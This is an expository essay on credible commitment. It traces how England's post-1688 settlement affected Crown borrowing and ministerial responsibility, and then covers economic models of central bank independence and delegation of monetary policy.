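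The larger disagreement concerns punishment. Deposing a king was dangerous and could start a war, so it was a poor response to a misspent grant. Parliament could withhold taxes instead, but with troops in the field this risked losing the war, and the king knew that members would hesitate. Over the following years Parliament found a safer method, holding ministers responsible for what the Crown did. The king could act only on advice, some minister had to answer for that advice, and Parliament could refuse money until that minister left office. A minister could no longer excuse himself by saying the king had ordered it. On the account Cox follows, the Earl of Sunderland's forced resignation in 1697 was the end of an era in which courtiers without responsible office could manage Parliament for the king.

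The poet John Dryden foresaw the result in 1681, when he wrote that a king who must always act on advice "can neither do wrong nor right, nor indeed anything". The change also made it easier for the people who carried out royal orders to refuse them. A minister who spent money unlawfully at the king's request now risked his own career, while the king might lose only a servant he could replace. Members of Parliament could therefore threaten ministers often and seldom had to carry out the threat.

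Ministerial responsibility explains everyday obedience better than the memory of 1649 does. Cox acknowledges that counting it as part of the settlement is unconventional. Much of it was never written down, and it developed over years. One of its important formal rules dates from 1706. It also depended on earlier limits on the king. Parliament could force out a minister because the king needed its money, and he needed its money because he couldn't safely collect taxes by force. The possibility of another 1688 may have mattered most to a king tempted to use force anyway.

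### Did the king bind himself?

North and Weingast write that the new institutions were "forced, often violently, upon the Crown". James II, who lost the most, agreed to none of them. William was not yet king when the Lords and Commons set out the rights they would "Claime Demand and Insist upon", so he accepted an office with restrictions attached rather than giving up powers he already held. But he was not powerless, since he had an army in the country. He had also encouraged people to seek a remedy for their grievances in the declaration that preceded his invasion. The Lords and Commons did not expressly make the throne conditional on the rights, but professed "intire Confidence" that he would respect them.

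William's later concessions come closer to self-binding. By 1693 he was a reigning king with a veto, and he accepted Parliament's control over long-term debt because he wanted money that lenders would not advance on his word alone. He resembles the king who accepted a council in order to borrow, except that William resisted the bargain until war and an expiring grant left him little choice. The judges' clause of 1701 fits the remark that persuaded Elster, that people in politics try only to bind others, because William agreed to a limit that would bind only his successors.

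Parliament did not legally bind itself. The Bill of Rights was to remain "the Law of this Realme for ever", but later Parliaments repealed some of its words in 1825 and in 1910 changed the declaration that the Bill required of new monarchs. In 1716 a sitting Parliament, with the king's assent, extended its own maximum life from three years to seven without holding an election. Hobbes would have recognised the king and Parliament acting together as a sovereign that could release itself from its own laws.

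Lenders in the 1690s could look to Parliament's control over the king's money and ministers to stop him from repeating the Stop of the Exchequer. But no law prevented the king and Parliament from doing it together, so a lender had to judge whether members of Parliament would see repaying him as in their interest.

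## Did the English settlement make the Crown a trusted borrower?

The amounts lenders advanced to the new government, and the interest they charged, are evidence of how much they trusted it. Economic historians have argued over these figures since 1989. They agree that the government borrowed far more after 1688 than any earlier king had, but disagree about whether its interest rates were those of a trusted borrower and how much the constitution had to do with its borrowing.

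### Sixteen million pounds in nine years

Just before the Revolution, the English government owed about £1 million, between 2 and 3 per cent of annual national income. It could borrow only small amounts for short periods, at rates of 6 to 30 per cent, while Holland was borrowing £5 million long term at 4 per cent. By 1697, after a long war with France, England's debt was nearly £17 million, about 40 per cent of national income. North and Weingast treat this jump as strong evidence that the settlement worked, and they follow the debt well into the next century.

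| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1700 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| 1714 | 6.2 | 36.2 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1740 | 6.2 | 47.4 |

Interest rates on government loans fell over the same years. The government paid 14 per cent on a long-term loan in January 1693, 6.3 per cent in 1697, 8 per cent in 1698, 6.25 per cent in 1707 and 5 per cent in 1721. By 1731 it could borrow at 3 per cent.

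A borrower who wants much more money usually has to pay a higher interest rate to attract new lenders. The English government borrowed more at lower rates, so North and Weingast concluded that lenders must have come to see it as a much safer risk. The government wasn't shrinking its debts through inflation either, since prices in 1730 were slightly lower than in 1688. Investors also seemed eager. The Bank of England's founders feared a slow response to its first subscription in 1694, but the public took up a third of the loan on the first day and all of it within about two weeks. Trading in short-dated private securities grew from £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s.

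The fall in rates looks steeper than it was, because the early loans were different kinds of contract. In March 1694 Parliament approved one loan at 14 per cent and another, which founded the Bank of England, at 8 per cent. Lenders' trust in the government can't have changed that much within a month. The Bank's subscribers accepted less interest because they also received the right to issue banknotes. *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) omits a 1693 loan from its own series for a similar reason. That loan was a tontine, in which payments due to investors who die go to the survivors, and the economist David Weir had shown that its very high rate came from a poor understanding of how tontines work.

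### Forty years of dear money

If those first loans are excluded, much of the remaining fall in borrowing costs came late. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, tracked the cost of British government debt from 1690 to 1790 and found that it stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. The risk premium, the extra interest lenders demand because they may not be repaid, rose in the decades after 1688.

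Sussman and Yafeh mainly compare Britain with Holland. British interest rates rose and fell with Dutch ones, although Holland had no revolution in 1688, so the causes were probably ones the two countries shared, such as wars and the supply of savings. Britain's debt per head stayed below Holland's until about 1780, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that gave property weaker protection. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

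Cox quotes a similar comparison that the historian Stephan Epstein had made for the early 1690s. The English Crown was offering 10 per cent on short-term loans when the Dutch Republic could borrow long term at 3 to 3.75 per cent, Venice at 4 to 5, France at 5 and Austria at 5 to 6. Louis XIV, who could raise money without a parliament, was paying about half the interest rate that William III was. Epstein attributed the later fall in English rates to a belated catch-up with the continental norm, which England achieved by copying continental methods of managing debt.

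North and Weingast could explain the slow decline in interest rates, because they expected lenders to need experience of the new institutions before trusting them. In the 1690s the government gave them little reason to. The taxes it had set aside for several loans brought in too little to pay the interest, so Parliament created the reserve fund of 1698. The historian Anne Murphy describes creditors of that decade who organised to protest after the state treated them badly. On her account, lenders had to press the state to become a reliable debtor even after the settlement, and their pressure may have helped make its promise credible.

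### What charities earned

North and Weingast also claimed that the settlement made private property safer. The economic historian Gregory Clark tested this claim in 1996. He reasoned that investors demand higher returns if they fear that a king will seize their assets, so a settlement that removed the fear should have lowered returns. He examined the returns English charities earned on land, tithes, houses, rent charges and private bonds between 1540 and 1837, and found no drop at 1688.

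Stasavage points out that these figures may be informative about private contracts but do not directly measure the Crown's credit. Cox, by contrast, thinks charities' assets were a low priority for any predatory king, so their returns would have stayed much the same whoever ruled. Projects that needed a permit from the Crown or Parliament, such as turnpike roads and navigable rivers, are better evidence. Before 1688 a king could grant one of these permits and then sell a competing one to somebody else.

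Cox models the choice of a road builder who has already obtained his permit. With probability *h* the state honours his rights and he collects the return *r*(*c*) on the amount *c* that he spends. Otherwise he gets nothing. Money he does not spend on the road earns a safe rate *r*₀, so he keeps building until the last pound satisfies

*h* × *r*′(*c*) = 1 + *r*₀

where *r*′(*c*) is what that last pound brings in if the state keeps its word. Suppose the safe rate is 5 per cent. If he thinks there is an even chance of losing the road, his last pound must promise £2.10. If he puts the chance of keeping it at 80 per cent, £1.31 is enough, and he builds more. Greater trust should thus lead to more investment, and Cox considers that a more direct test than the total return Clark measured.

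Investment did increase. According to the economic historian Dan Bogart, about as much road and river improvement was completed between 1695 and 1709 as in the 85 years before the Revolution. Average investment more than doubled, from £5,000 in 1660–1688 to £11,600 in 1689–1749. Some of this increase came from Parliament starting to meet every year, since builders could now expect it to be sitting and to pass their bills. The proportion of all legislative proposals that succeeded rose from under 30 per cent before 1688 to 59 per cent in 1701–1715. Bogart's figures suggest that people who needed something from the state gained. They don't show that ordinary landowners or shopkeepers were more secure after 1688, and Cox himself concludes that enforcement of existing domestic property rights changed little.

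### How much lenders would risk

Cox thinks the argument about the Crown's own debt has also relied too heavily on interest rates. He cites a model by the economist James Robinson in which lenders respond to a risky ruler only by limiting how much they lend. In the loan example, default would cost the king with a council 120, so he repays the 110 he owes. If a nervous lender demanded 125 to cover his risk, the demand itself would lead the king to default, because defaulting would now be cheaper than repaying. The lender would do better to lend less, or for a shorter time. Cox doesn't think this always holds, but he expects distrust to show up mainly in the amount of lending.

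The records are also a problem, because historians can observe the rate on a loan only if somebody made the loan. The Stuarts had no voluntary long-term debt, and a series of rates that begins in 1693 leaves out the years when the rate needed was, in effect, too high for any loan to be made.

Cox finds that English government borrowing and tax revenue rose abruptly. Funded debt, which is long-term debt backed by pledged taxes, was zero from 1600 until 1693. In constant pounds it reached £1.2 million in 1695, £4.1 million in 1705 and £29.6 million in 1715. Short-term debt had stayed near £1 million since the 1630s, then rose roughly fivefold by 1695. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, and had doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

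Cox gives a political explanation for the missing long-term debt. Anyone who lends to a government for decades needs to know that it can raise new taxes if the old ones fall short. Continental kings had enough control over their taxes to give that assurance. The Stuarts did not, because they had to bargain for new taxes with a Parliament they were trying to escape. William already understood long-term debt when he arrived in England, but no funded debt appeared until he struck a bargain with Parliament in 1693. In Cox's view, the catch-up Epstein describes could not have started earlier, however skilled the Treasury became.

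War could also explain the borrowing, since a king at peace has little reason to borrow £17 million. Cox tried to separate the effects of war and the settlement by adding up the loans authorised in the acts that granted money to the Crown. Under Charles II, between 1672 and 1684, these loans came to about 5 per cent of the Crown's yearly income, and they were no higher during his war with the Dutch than after it. They came to 75 per cent in the first three years of William and Mary's reign, and were still 46 per cent in 1699 and 1700, after the French war had ended.

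This is good evidence that Parliament's part in borrowing changed for reasons other than war. It is weaker evidence about lenders' trust, because Parliament can authorise a loan that few people want to make. Lenders slightly exceeded the £370,000 that one act of 1689 allowed, but under another they supplied only £238,000 of a possible £300,000. Still, they can't have distrusted the new government entirely, because over the following decade they lent sums that no Stuart had been able to borrow on any terms.

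Cox also reads the interest rates differently from Sussman and Yafeh, partly by separating long loans from short ones. In Sussman and Yafeh's data, long-term borrowing cost 13.5 per cent in 1694 and 8.5 per cent in 1699. The short-term rate fell from the 10 per cent given by Epstein to between 7 and 9. Lenders generally charge a new borrower extra until they know him, and the king acting with Parliament was a new borrower. Cox compares William's government with the Stuarts and finds an improvement, whereas Sussman and Yafeh compare it with the Dutch and find its borrowing expensive. Both are right about the figures, but lenders still had doubts about the English government if they charged it 8.5 per cent when the Dutch paid under 4.

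### Whigs, Tories and the price of Bank stock

Stasavage thinks lenders had reason to doubt that they would be repaid, because many members of Parliament could have gained from a default. North and Weingast's argument had relied on members having wealth to protect. But most members owned land, and the government serviced its debts partly by taxing land. If it stopped paying lenders, it could cut landowners' taxes. Stasavage cites an estimate by the historian Geoffrey Holmes that only about one in seven members of the Commons belonged to the "monied" interest that lent to the state.

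He therefore asks when a legislature full of landowners would protect a minority of lenders. In the simplest case, a single assembly decides whether to raise money by taxing land or by a levy on capital, which could take the form of default. The member with the median view determines the outcome, so lenders are safe if they hold a majority of seats, even though no second body can block a decision. A credible commitment therefore does not require several veto players. Having several is not sufficient either, because landowners might control all of them, or the veto players might fail to agree on the new taxes needed to pay a debt.

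A central bank can change the outcome of that deadlock. The Bank of England could stop the flow of money to the government after a default, so inaction would paralyse the government instead of hurting only the lenders. Removing the Bank's privileges would take an act of Parliament, which lenders with enough allies in either house could block. Stasavage concludes that a government's promise to repay is believable if lenders control every veto player, or if they control one and there is such a bank. Lenders too few to control a veto player themselves can get the same protection by joining a larger coalition that votes together, provided the coalition has that control.

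In England this coalition was the Whig party. Whigs supported the Bank and the debt, along with toleration for Protestants outside the Church of England, a Protestant succession and war against France. A Whig landowner who cared about the succession had reason to vote for the lenders' interests in return for their votes on his. Between 1694 and 1715 the Bank had thirty Whig directors and three Tory ones. In the surviving records, more than 85 per cent of members of the Commons never voted across party lines. The Whigs enforced party voting partly through clubs, which could exclude a member who strayed, and partly through their leaders' influence over who stood for election. When they held the Commons between 1708 and 1710, they raised the tax on land, although most of them were landowners.

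Control of the government changed hands several times in the early eighteenth century, which gave Stasavage a way to test the argument.

| Years | Who controlled the government | The government's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1701–1708 | Whigs led the Lords but not the Commons, under a mixed ministry | Fairly low interest rates |
| 1708–1709 | Whigs held both houses and most of the ministry | Low interest rates |
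| 1710–1714 | Tories held the ministry and the Commons, and from 1712 the Lords | Higher interest rates, and a fall in Bank stock |
| From 1715 | Whigs held both houses | Very low interest rates |

The price of Bank of England stock fell by 20 per cent between July 1710, when a Tory ministry took office, and the start of November, a month after the Tories won a landslide in the Commons. People at the time blamed the Tories' hostility to the Bank. They also feared that if the exiled Stuart claimant took the throne, which seemed likelier under the Tories, he would renounce every debt incurred since 1688. The next year the government set up the South Sea Company and converted its overdue navy debts into the company's shares. Investors had joined the earlier companies voluntarily, but the navy's creditors had no other prospect of payment. Stasavage counts the conversion as a unilateral change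 of contract, made by the Crown's ministers and Parliament together.

He also compared rates on long-term loans between 1690 and 1730 with the number of houses of Parliament the Whigs controlled. After allowing for the amount borrowed, inflation, lottery prizes and a general downward trend, he found that rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did.

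The number of loans is small, and the return of peace also helps to explain why borrowing became cheap under the Whigs after 1715, since Britain was at war from 1702 to 1713. War does less to explain why the cost of borrowing rose in 1710, because Britain had already been fighting for eight years. Stasavage adds that rates after 1715 were lower than in any earlier period of peace.

The dates don't entirely fit his own conditions, though. The Whigs still controlled the Lords when Bank stock fell in 1710, so by his reasoning one friendly house and a bank should have kept lenders calm. Perhaps lenders expected the Whigs to lose their majority there, as they did in 1712 when Queen Anne created twelve new Tory peers. A veto gives less protection if the sovereign can appoint the people who hold it.

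Stasavage shows more convincingly that several veto players are not enough to secure a government's credit than that they are unnecessary. England had them throughout these years, and its credit still rose and fell with the party in power. The claim that they are unnecessary rests mostly on the model. *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (Stasavage 2015) describes one common reading of this history as an "impartial story" of limits on the executive and better monitoring. The Whig evidence fits that story less well, because the lenders were safest when their own side was in power.

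### Borrowing without an English constitution

The kings of France could override most opposition at home, and they knew that this frightened lenders. So from the sixteenth century they borrowed through corporate bodies, which were either groups of officials who had bought their posts or the assemblies of provinces such as Burgundy. If the king failed to pay, these bodies could in theory seize tax revenue to cover the debt. Hilton Root, a political economist, argued that this made the king's promise more believable. In the loan example's terms, the king had set up a council that could withhold his money.

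The council could not stand up to him. Stasavage recounts that after 1715 the government threatened to prosecute its creditors for usury and other trumped-up offences. It pressed office-holders to accept new terms by threatening to sell more offices, which would have cut the value of theirs. The Burgundy assembly could borrow more cheaply than the king, and it passed the money on to him. But provincial assemblies supplied only 2.5 per cent of royal finance between 1689 and 1715, and somewhat over 16 per cent late in the eighteenth century.

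France defaulted after Louis XIV's death in 1715 and again in 1759 and 1770. François Velde and David Weir found that in the middle of the century France paid more on its bonds than Britain paid on similar ones. They concluded that the gap was a risk premium, since differences in inflation could not readily explain it. A general shortage of money in France can't explain it either, if Flandreau, Galimard and colleagues are right in *The Bell Jar* that merchants in Paris, London and Amsterdam borrowed at much the same low rates.

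A parliament might not have saved France's creditors. When Louis XIV died, some ministers urged the Regent, who governed for the young Louis XV, to summon the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614. The duc de Saint-Simon, one of the plan's main supporters, wanted the assembly to default. He expected most of the deputies to come from the provinces, while the king's creditors were Paris financiers. He thought the deputies would choose bankruptcy over new taxes, with "little heed to the ruin and the cries" it caused, and that the Regent would escape the blame. The Regent never called the Estates and defaulted by himself, so nobody can know whether Saint-Simon was right, but his reasoning is close to Stasavage's. France had no national party that could have united provincial landowners with Paris lenders.

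A bank did not help either when the ruler could command it. The Scottish financier John Law had argued that an able absolute prince could borrow on better terms than a limited one, and in 1716 he persuaded the Regent to let him found a bank on the English model. Parliament strictly limited by statute the notes that the Bank of England could issue, but Law's bank issued notes subject to royal approval, and the Regent wanted them to reduce the royal debt and reward his friends. Prices in Paris rose by 70 per cent between August 1719 and September 1720, which wiped out much of the real value of the debts.

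Philip II of Spain (reigned 1556–1598) comes closer to supporting Law. He stopped payment on his bankers' loans in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596, but he could borrow again each time, partly because lenders could see that his income usually allowed him to pay. Castile's long-term debt rose from 5 million ducats in 1515 to 83 million in 1600, but by Cox's figures its revenue grew almost as fast, from under 1 million ducats a year to 13 million. Some of this revenue came from American silver and gold, and Philip could raise several taxes without anyone's consent.

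Philip II's lenders also acted together. The economic historians Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth trace his credit largely to the Genoese banking families who lent to him in overlapping groups. A banker who made a separate deal with the king during a default would have fallen out with partners he depended on for other business. Philip needed regular advances to pay armies far from Spain, so he had to settle with the group, typically by giving it long-term bonds for part of what he owed. The families earned enough in good years to tolerate an occasional bad one. Like Myerson's captains, they could discipline their ruler because they knew how he treated each of them and because he could not manage without them. Such lending can work without a constitution as long as the king keeps needing the same lenders. But the families still lost money at each default, which English creditors hoped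 to avoid.

### Cheap money before 1688

The claim that the 1688 settlement made the Crown a trusted borrower depends a good deal on whether interest rates were already falling. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman 2022) uses the account books of the Corporation of London, the city's government and a borrower historians had mostly ignored, to reconstruct the rates it paid each year from 1638 to 1683. Interest rates in London fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, in step with those elsewhere in Europe. Around 1680 the Corporation briefly paid 4 per cent, about the same as in Amsterdam. Rates in the two cities diverged after the Revolution and did not converge again until the 1730s.

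Interest rates on private loans from Child's Bank in London also rose after 1688, from an average of 4.55 per cent in the 1680s. William's government may have caused some of the increase by competing for the same savings to pay for its war.

London therefore had cheap credit before the Revolution, which weakens any argument that the settlement introduced the low rates of the 1730s. But lenders still distrusted the Stuart Crown. While the Corporation paid 4 per cent, the Crown paid at least 6 and sometimes 30, and lenders in the same city would not lend to it long term at all. Nor did a low rate prove that a borrower was safe. In 1683, three years after its rate reached 4 per cent, the Corporation stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt.

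The order of events best supports a fairly narrow claim, that Parliament's control over taxes and loans helped the Crown to borrow. Within a few years of gaining that control, Parliament was authorising debts on a new scale, and long-term borrowing began when William accepted Parliament's terms. Few other changes happened so suddenly or at the right moment. The war explains why William wanted the money but not why people lent it to him, since Charles II had also wanted money for a war and had been reduced to seizing it from his bankers.

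The claim that the settlement let the government borrow cheaply is harder to defend, because low rates came forty years later. In those years Britain improved its tax collection, made peace with France, came under long Whig rule and built up a record of paying interest. Any of these could have lowered the rate. The constitution may still have contributed, if its rules made payment likely but lenders believed this only after watching for a generation. A steady fall in rates would fit that account, but the setback of 1710 suggests that lenders watched elections as well as the payment record.

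The Tory years suggest that the government's need for new loans may have protected lenders more than vetoes did. The Tories disliked both the debt and the Bank, and from 1712 they controlled the ministry, the Commons and the Lords, so no veto stood in their way. They had already forced the navy's creditors into South Sea shares, but they left the Bank in place and kept paying the long-term debt. Until 1713 they were also fighting a war that they could not finance without new loans.

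## Why governments hand monetary policy to independent central banks

A government can repay every penny it owes and still cheat its lenders if it lets prices rise first. The French Regent did this in 1720 with the help of John Law's bank. Many modern governments have tried to stop themselves from doing the same by giving control of monetary policy to a central bank they cannot instruct. This is delegation, which means handing a decision to an agent whose aims or incentives differ from one's own.

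### What a surprise is worth

Inflation helps a government only if people have not allowed for it. Suppose firms and workers agree on wages for the coming year in the belief that prices will hold steady, and prices then rise by 4 per cent. Employers take in more money but pay the same wages, so they hire more people. Kydland and Prescott wrote this as

*u* = *u*\* + λ(πᵉ − π)

where *u* is unemployment, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ is a positive constant. The term *u*\* is the "natural" rate of unemployment, which prevails when nobody is surprised. Only the gap between expected and actual inflation moves unemployment away from it.

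A well-meaning government may want to push unemployment below that rate. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) points out that income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society as a whole. Surprise inflation that gets them to work more can therefore benefit citizens as well as the government.

Surprise inflation also shrinks the government's debts in real terms, because they are fixed sums of money. Barro and Gordon put the American public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so an unexpected 1 per cent of inflation would have cut its real value by about $10 billion. Private investors held only some $700 billion of the debt, so the gain would have been closer to $7 billion, but that is still nearly as much as the government earned from creating new money that year. Barro and Gordon compare this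 with an unannounced tax on capital. The surprise doesn't discourage lending, because people have already bought the bonds. If investors expect the inflation, they demand higher interest and the government gains nothing.

### Four per cent inflation and nothing to show for it

Barro and Gordon combine these gains with the harm that inflation does. In each period the government wants to make its loss as small as possible:

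loss = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here *a* measures how much inflation hurts and *b* measures how much surprise inflation is worth. Because π is squared, each extra point of inflation hurts more than the one before. Barro and Gordon concede that economists cannot explain very convincingly why inflation is so costly, although people plainly dislike it.

Let *a* = 1 and *b* = 4. By the time the government acts, people have already settled their wages and bought their bonds, so πᵉ can no longer change. An extra point of inflation then brings a benefit of 4 and a harm of π, so the government raises inflation until π = *b*/*a*, or 4 per cent.

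| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government delivers | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4% | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | 8 |
| 4% | 0 | 16 |

The government does better by 8 if it delivers 4 per cent inflation, whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent and build it into wages and interest rates. Inflation is then 4 per cent, unemployment stays where it was, and the loss is 8. Economists call this the outcome under discretion, where the government decides afresh each time.

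If people believed a promise of zero inflation and the government kept it, the loss would be 0. But once people believed the promise, the government could lower the loss to −8 by breaking it, so they don't believe it. The government can't easily prove them wrong, because if it keeps prices stable when everyone expects 4 per cent inflation, wages turn out too high, firms lay people off and the loss is 16.

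This is the same time inconsistency that undermined the king's loan. Kydland and Prescott had reached the result in 1977 with a diagram, and it helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. They used it to argue against the usual advice to governments at the time, which was to choose whatever policy looked best in the current situation.

### How far reputation can go

Barro and Gordon asked whether a government's concern for its reputation could replace a binding rule. They assumed that after a government breaks its word, people expect 4 per cent inflation for one period and then trust it again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation brings a gain of 8 now and a loss of 8 in the next period. The government breaks the promise because it gives less weight to a future loss than to a gain today.

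A more modest promise can survive. Let *q* be the weight that the government gives today to a loss in the next period, with 1 meaning that it counts in full. The lowest inflation it can credibly promise is

π = (*b*/*a*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*)

This is about 0.2 per cent when *q* is 0.9 and 1.3 per cent when *q* is 0.5. Barro and Gordon expect *q* to fall in wartime, much as a king in danger of losing his throne cares less about his credit, so inflation should rise during wars.

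The government would have more to lose by breaking its promise if people stayed distrustful for longer. In the example, a government that could never regain their trust would keep a promise of zero inflation as long as *q* was at least one half. But Barro and Gordon found no satisfactory way to determine how long people would stay distrustful. If prices also moved for reasons outside the government's control, people could not always tell whether it had broken its promise, and would sometimes punish an honest government. Reputation also fails to restrain the government if everyone knows which period will be the last. The government has no reason to protect its reputation in that period, so people expect it to break its promise then, whatever it has done before. It therefore gains nothing by keeping its promise in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

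### A stern banker or a fined one

The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the public's *a* is 1 and the banker's is 4, the banker chooses *b*/*a* = 1 per cent inflation. People expect 1 per cent, and the public's loss falls from 8 to 0.5. The banker does not need to promise low inflation, because he already wants it. This remedy depends on the banker's character, and it works only if people can tell that he dislikes inflation as much as he seems to.

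Such a banker also does too little in response to large supply shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that employment then varies more than it should, and concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

Barro and Gordon's formula can illustrate this if *b*, the value of surprise inflation, changes from year to year. Suppose *b* is 6 in half of years, because of a war or a recession, and 2 in the rest, and people form expectations before they know which kind of year is coming. The best rule is then to have 2 per cent inflation in the bad years and let prices fall by 2 per cent in the quiet ones. People rightly expect zero inflation on average, and the helpful surprise comes when they need it most. The drawback is a mild slump in the quiet years, which Barro and Gordon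 call biting the bullet.

| Who sets inflation | Bad year (*b* = 6) | Quiet year (*b* = 2) | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, deciding afresh each year | 6% | 2% | 6 |
| Banker who must always deliver zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stern banker (*a* = 4) | 1.5% | 0.5% | −0.38 |
| Banker fined 4 for each point of inflation | 2% | −2% | −2 |

Under the stern banker, inflation varies only a quarter as much as it would under the best rule. In this example the ideal banker has an *a* of 5, which improves the result only slightly, to −0.40.

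The last row shows the remedy from Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995). The banker shares the public's aims, but his reward falls as inflation rises. A fine of 4 per point cancels the average temptation, so he chooses π = *b* − 4, which is the best rule. He can still respond to a bad year as freely as before, because the fine per point is the same every year. Walsh found that such a contract works even if the banker knows things about the economy that the government doesn't.

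According to Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, the economist Lars Svensson showed that a government can get a similar effect without levying an actual fine, by giving the bank a lower inflation target than the public would choose. If the banker in the example aims at −4 per cent, his loss contains (π + 4)²/2, which equals π²/2 + 4π + 8. The first term is the public's own dislike of inflation, the second is the fine of 4 per point, and the constant affects no decision.

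Walsh compared real institutions with his contract in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability as the Sole Objective of Monetary Policy* (1995). New Zealand's came closest to it because they had clear procedures for setting short-run targets and holding the bank to account, though he noted that nothing had yet really tested these procedures. European governments had concentrated on keeping politicians away from their central banks and had paid less attention to the incentives of the people who ran them.

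### Who holds the government to the contract?

The fine works only if the banker expects to pay it. Once people have agreed on wages in the belief that inflation will be zero, the government would gain 8 by telling him that it will waive the fine. It could also replace a stern banker with a milder one. The economist Bennett McCallum raised this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that if there is no way to make a binding commitment, the problem applies to the government and the bank taken together, so contracts between them "merely relocate it". Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, similarly argued in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (King 2004) that a society cannot commit itself to enforce a contract with its central bank.

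Hobbes would have recognised the argument, since a government that can appoint a central banker can also overrule him. But doing so may bring lost votes and legal trouble. Suppose these amount to a fixed loss of 5. If the government still gains 3 on balance by overruling the bank, people foresee this and delegation achieves nothing. If the loss is 10, the government leaves the bank alone in an ordinary year. In a war year with *b* = 6, though, overruling a bank that always delivers zero inflation would be worth 18, so the government would accept the loss of 10. A prudent banker would foresee this and allow some inflation to avoid being overruled. That is not entirely bad, because the public also gains most from flexibility in such a year.

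*Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Jensen 1997) analyses the case where the government's loss from replacing the banker rises with the square of the change. In the example, suppose the loss from lowering the fine is *k*/2 times the square of the reduction. Inflation is then 4/(1 + *k*) per cent, which is 2 per cent when *k* = 1 and 1 per cent when *k* = 3. It stays above zero for any finite *k*, because the loss from a very small change is close to zero and the government always gains by relaxing the terms a little. A fixed loss for any change deters these small steps too, so a law that makes all interference conspicuous, however minor, should protect a bank better than one that penalises only drastic interference.

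Jensen also found that costs of this kind improve on the outcome of pure discretion but make the best policy harder to sustain. This can happen if the costs make the aftermath of a broken promise more bearable, because in Barro and Gordon's account the government keeps its word to avoid a bad aftermath.

Bilbiie goes further than McCallum and Jensen. In his models the government would never offer the ideal contract, because it faces the same temptation when choosing a contract as when choosing inflation. It picks terms that lead back to the outcome under discretion, and making those terms harder to revise only postpones the problem unless the government is infinitely averse to changing them. His title refers to the deus ex machina of Greek drama, because he thinks economists who assume that the government will honour the ideal contract rely on a similar device. He concludes that a bank's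 actual independence and its own reputation matter more than a well-designed contract.

McCallum also doubted that the temptation is as strong as the model implies. An unbound bank can choose not to pursue the gain, and it can respond to recessions while keeping inflation low on average. This does not explain why people would trust such a bank before it had a record. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued from experience in 1997 that policymakers do not try to push output above its natural level. If so, *b* may be close to zero for central bankers, though a finance minister whose government has large debts still has a reason to want inflation. Bilbiie answers that commitment would help even if *b* is zero. When a shock forces a choice between steady output and steady prices, a bank that cannot commit itself protects output too much and prices too little.

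### Making the power hard to take back

Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, reply to McCallum that political institutions can slow down any attempt to undo the delegation of monetary policy, reduce what the government gains from it, or prevent it altogether. They cite the separation of powers as one source of such obstacles and the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. The treaty that guarantees the bank's independence can change only if every member state agrees, so a finance minister who wants more inflation cannot get it by winning a vote at home.

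Delaying a policy change can be enough to remove the gain from surprise inflation, because people have time to adjust. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might legislate monetary policy rules that take effect only after two years. By then most workers would have renegotiated their wages, and the government would gain little from the change. Delay gives less protection to holders of thirty-year bonds, who can sell only at a price that already reflects the bad news. In *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, Clayton and Schaab (2023) apply similar reasoning to the central bank, which they would let adjust its own target as the economy changes, provided that it does so one period in advance.

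Lawmakers have mostly relied on four other devices, and each obstructs a different way of taking control of the bank.

- **Long, staggered terms.** If the members of a bank's board serve for many years and their terms end at different times, a new government inherits most of the board and can replace only a few members at once. It needs patience, or vacancies that come early.
- **Removal only for cause.** The government may dismiss a member for misconduct or neglect of duty but not for setting interest rates it dislikes. This protects the member only if a court will reinstate him, or if the government expects that it would.
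- **A published target.** Everyone can compare actual inflation with the announced figure. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that any departure from them would be obvious, and a public number also makes it harder for a minister to ask the bank quietly for a little more inflation.
- **A ban on lending to the government.** A treasury that can order the bank to create money for its deficit does not need to control interest rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* counts the power to refuse such requests among the main elements of independence, alongside a board isolated from politics.

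The ban on lending to the government resembles the limit that Parliament put on the Bank of England in 1694, but Parliament was then protecting itself against the king. A modern legislature that imposes such a ban is restraining a government that most of its own members usually support, or sometimes restraining itself.

*Institutions for Monetary Stability* proposes a further layer, in which politicians would choose only a board of trustees that stands between them and the bank's policymakers. A government would take longer to pack two boards than one. But the trustees could also protect a bank that was performing badly, a drawback of every device that shields good officials from interference.

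In most countries an ordinary majority can repeal all of these rules, so their strength depends on who would object to repeal. Surprise inflation hurts savers and pensioners on fixed incomes, while fixed-rate borrowers gain from it. A central bank's independence is probably less secure in a country where debtors outnumber savers, much as English lenders were at greater risk when the Tories won.

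## How far central bank independence has held, from Britain in 1997 to the United States in 2026

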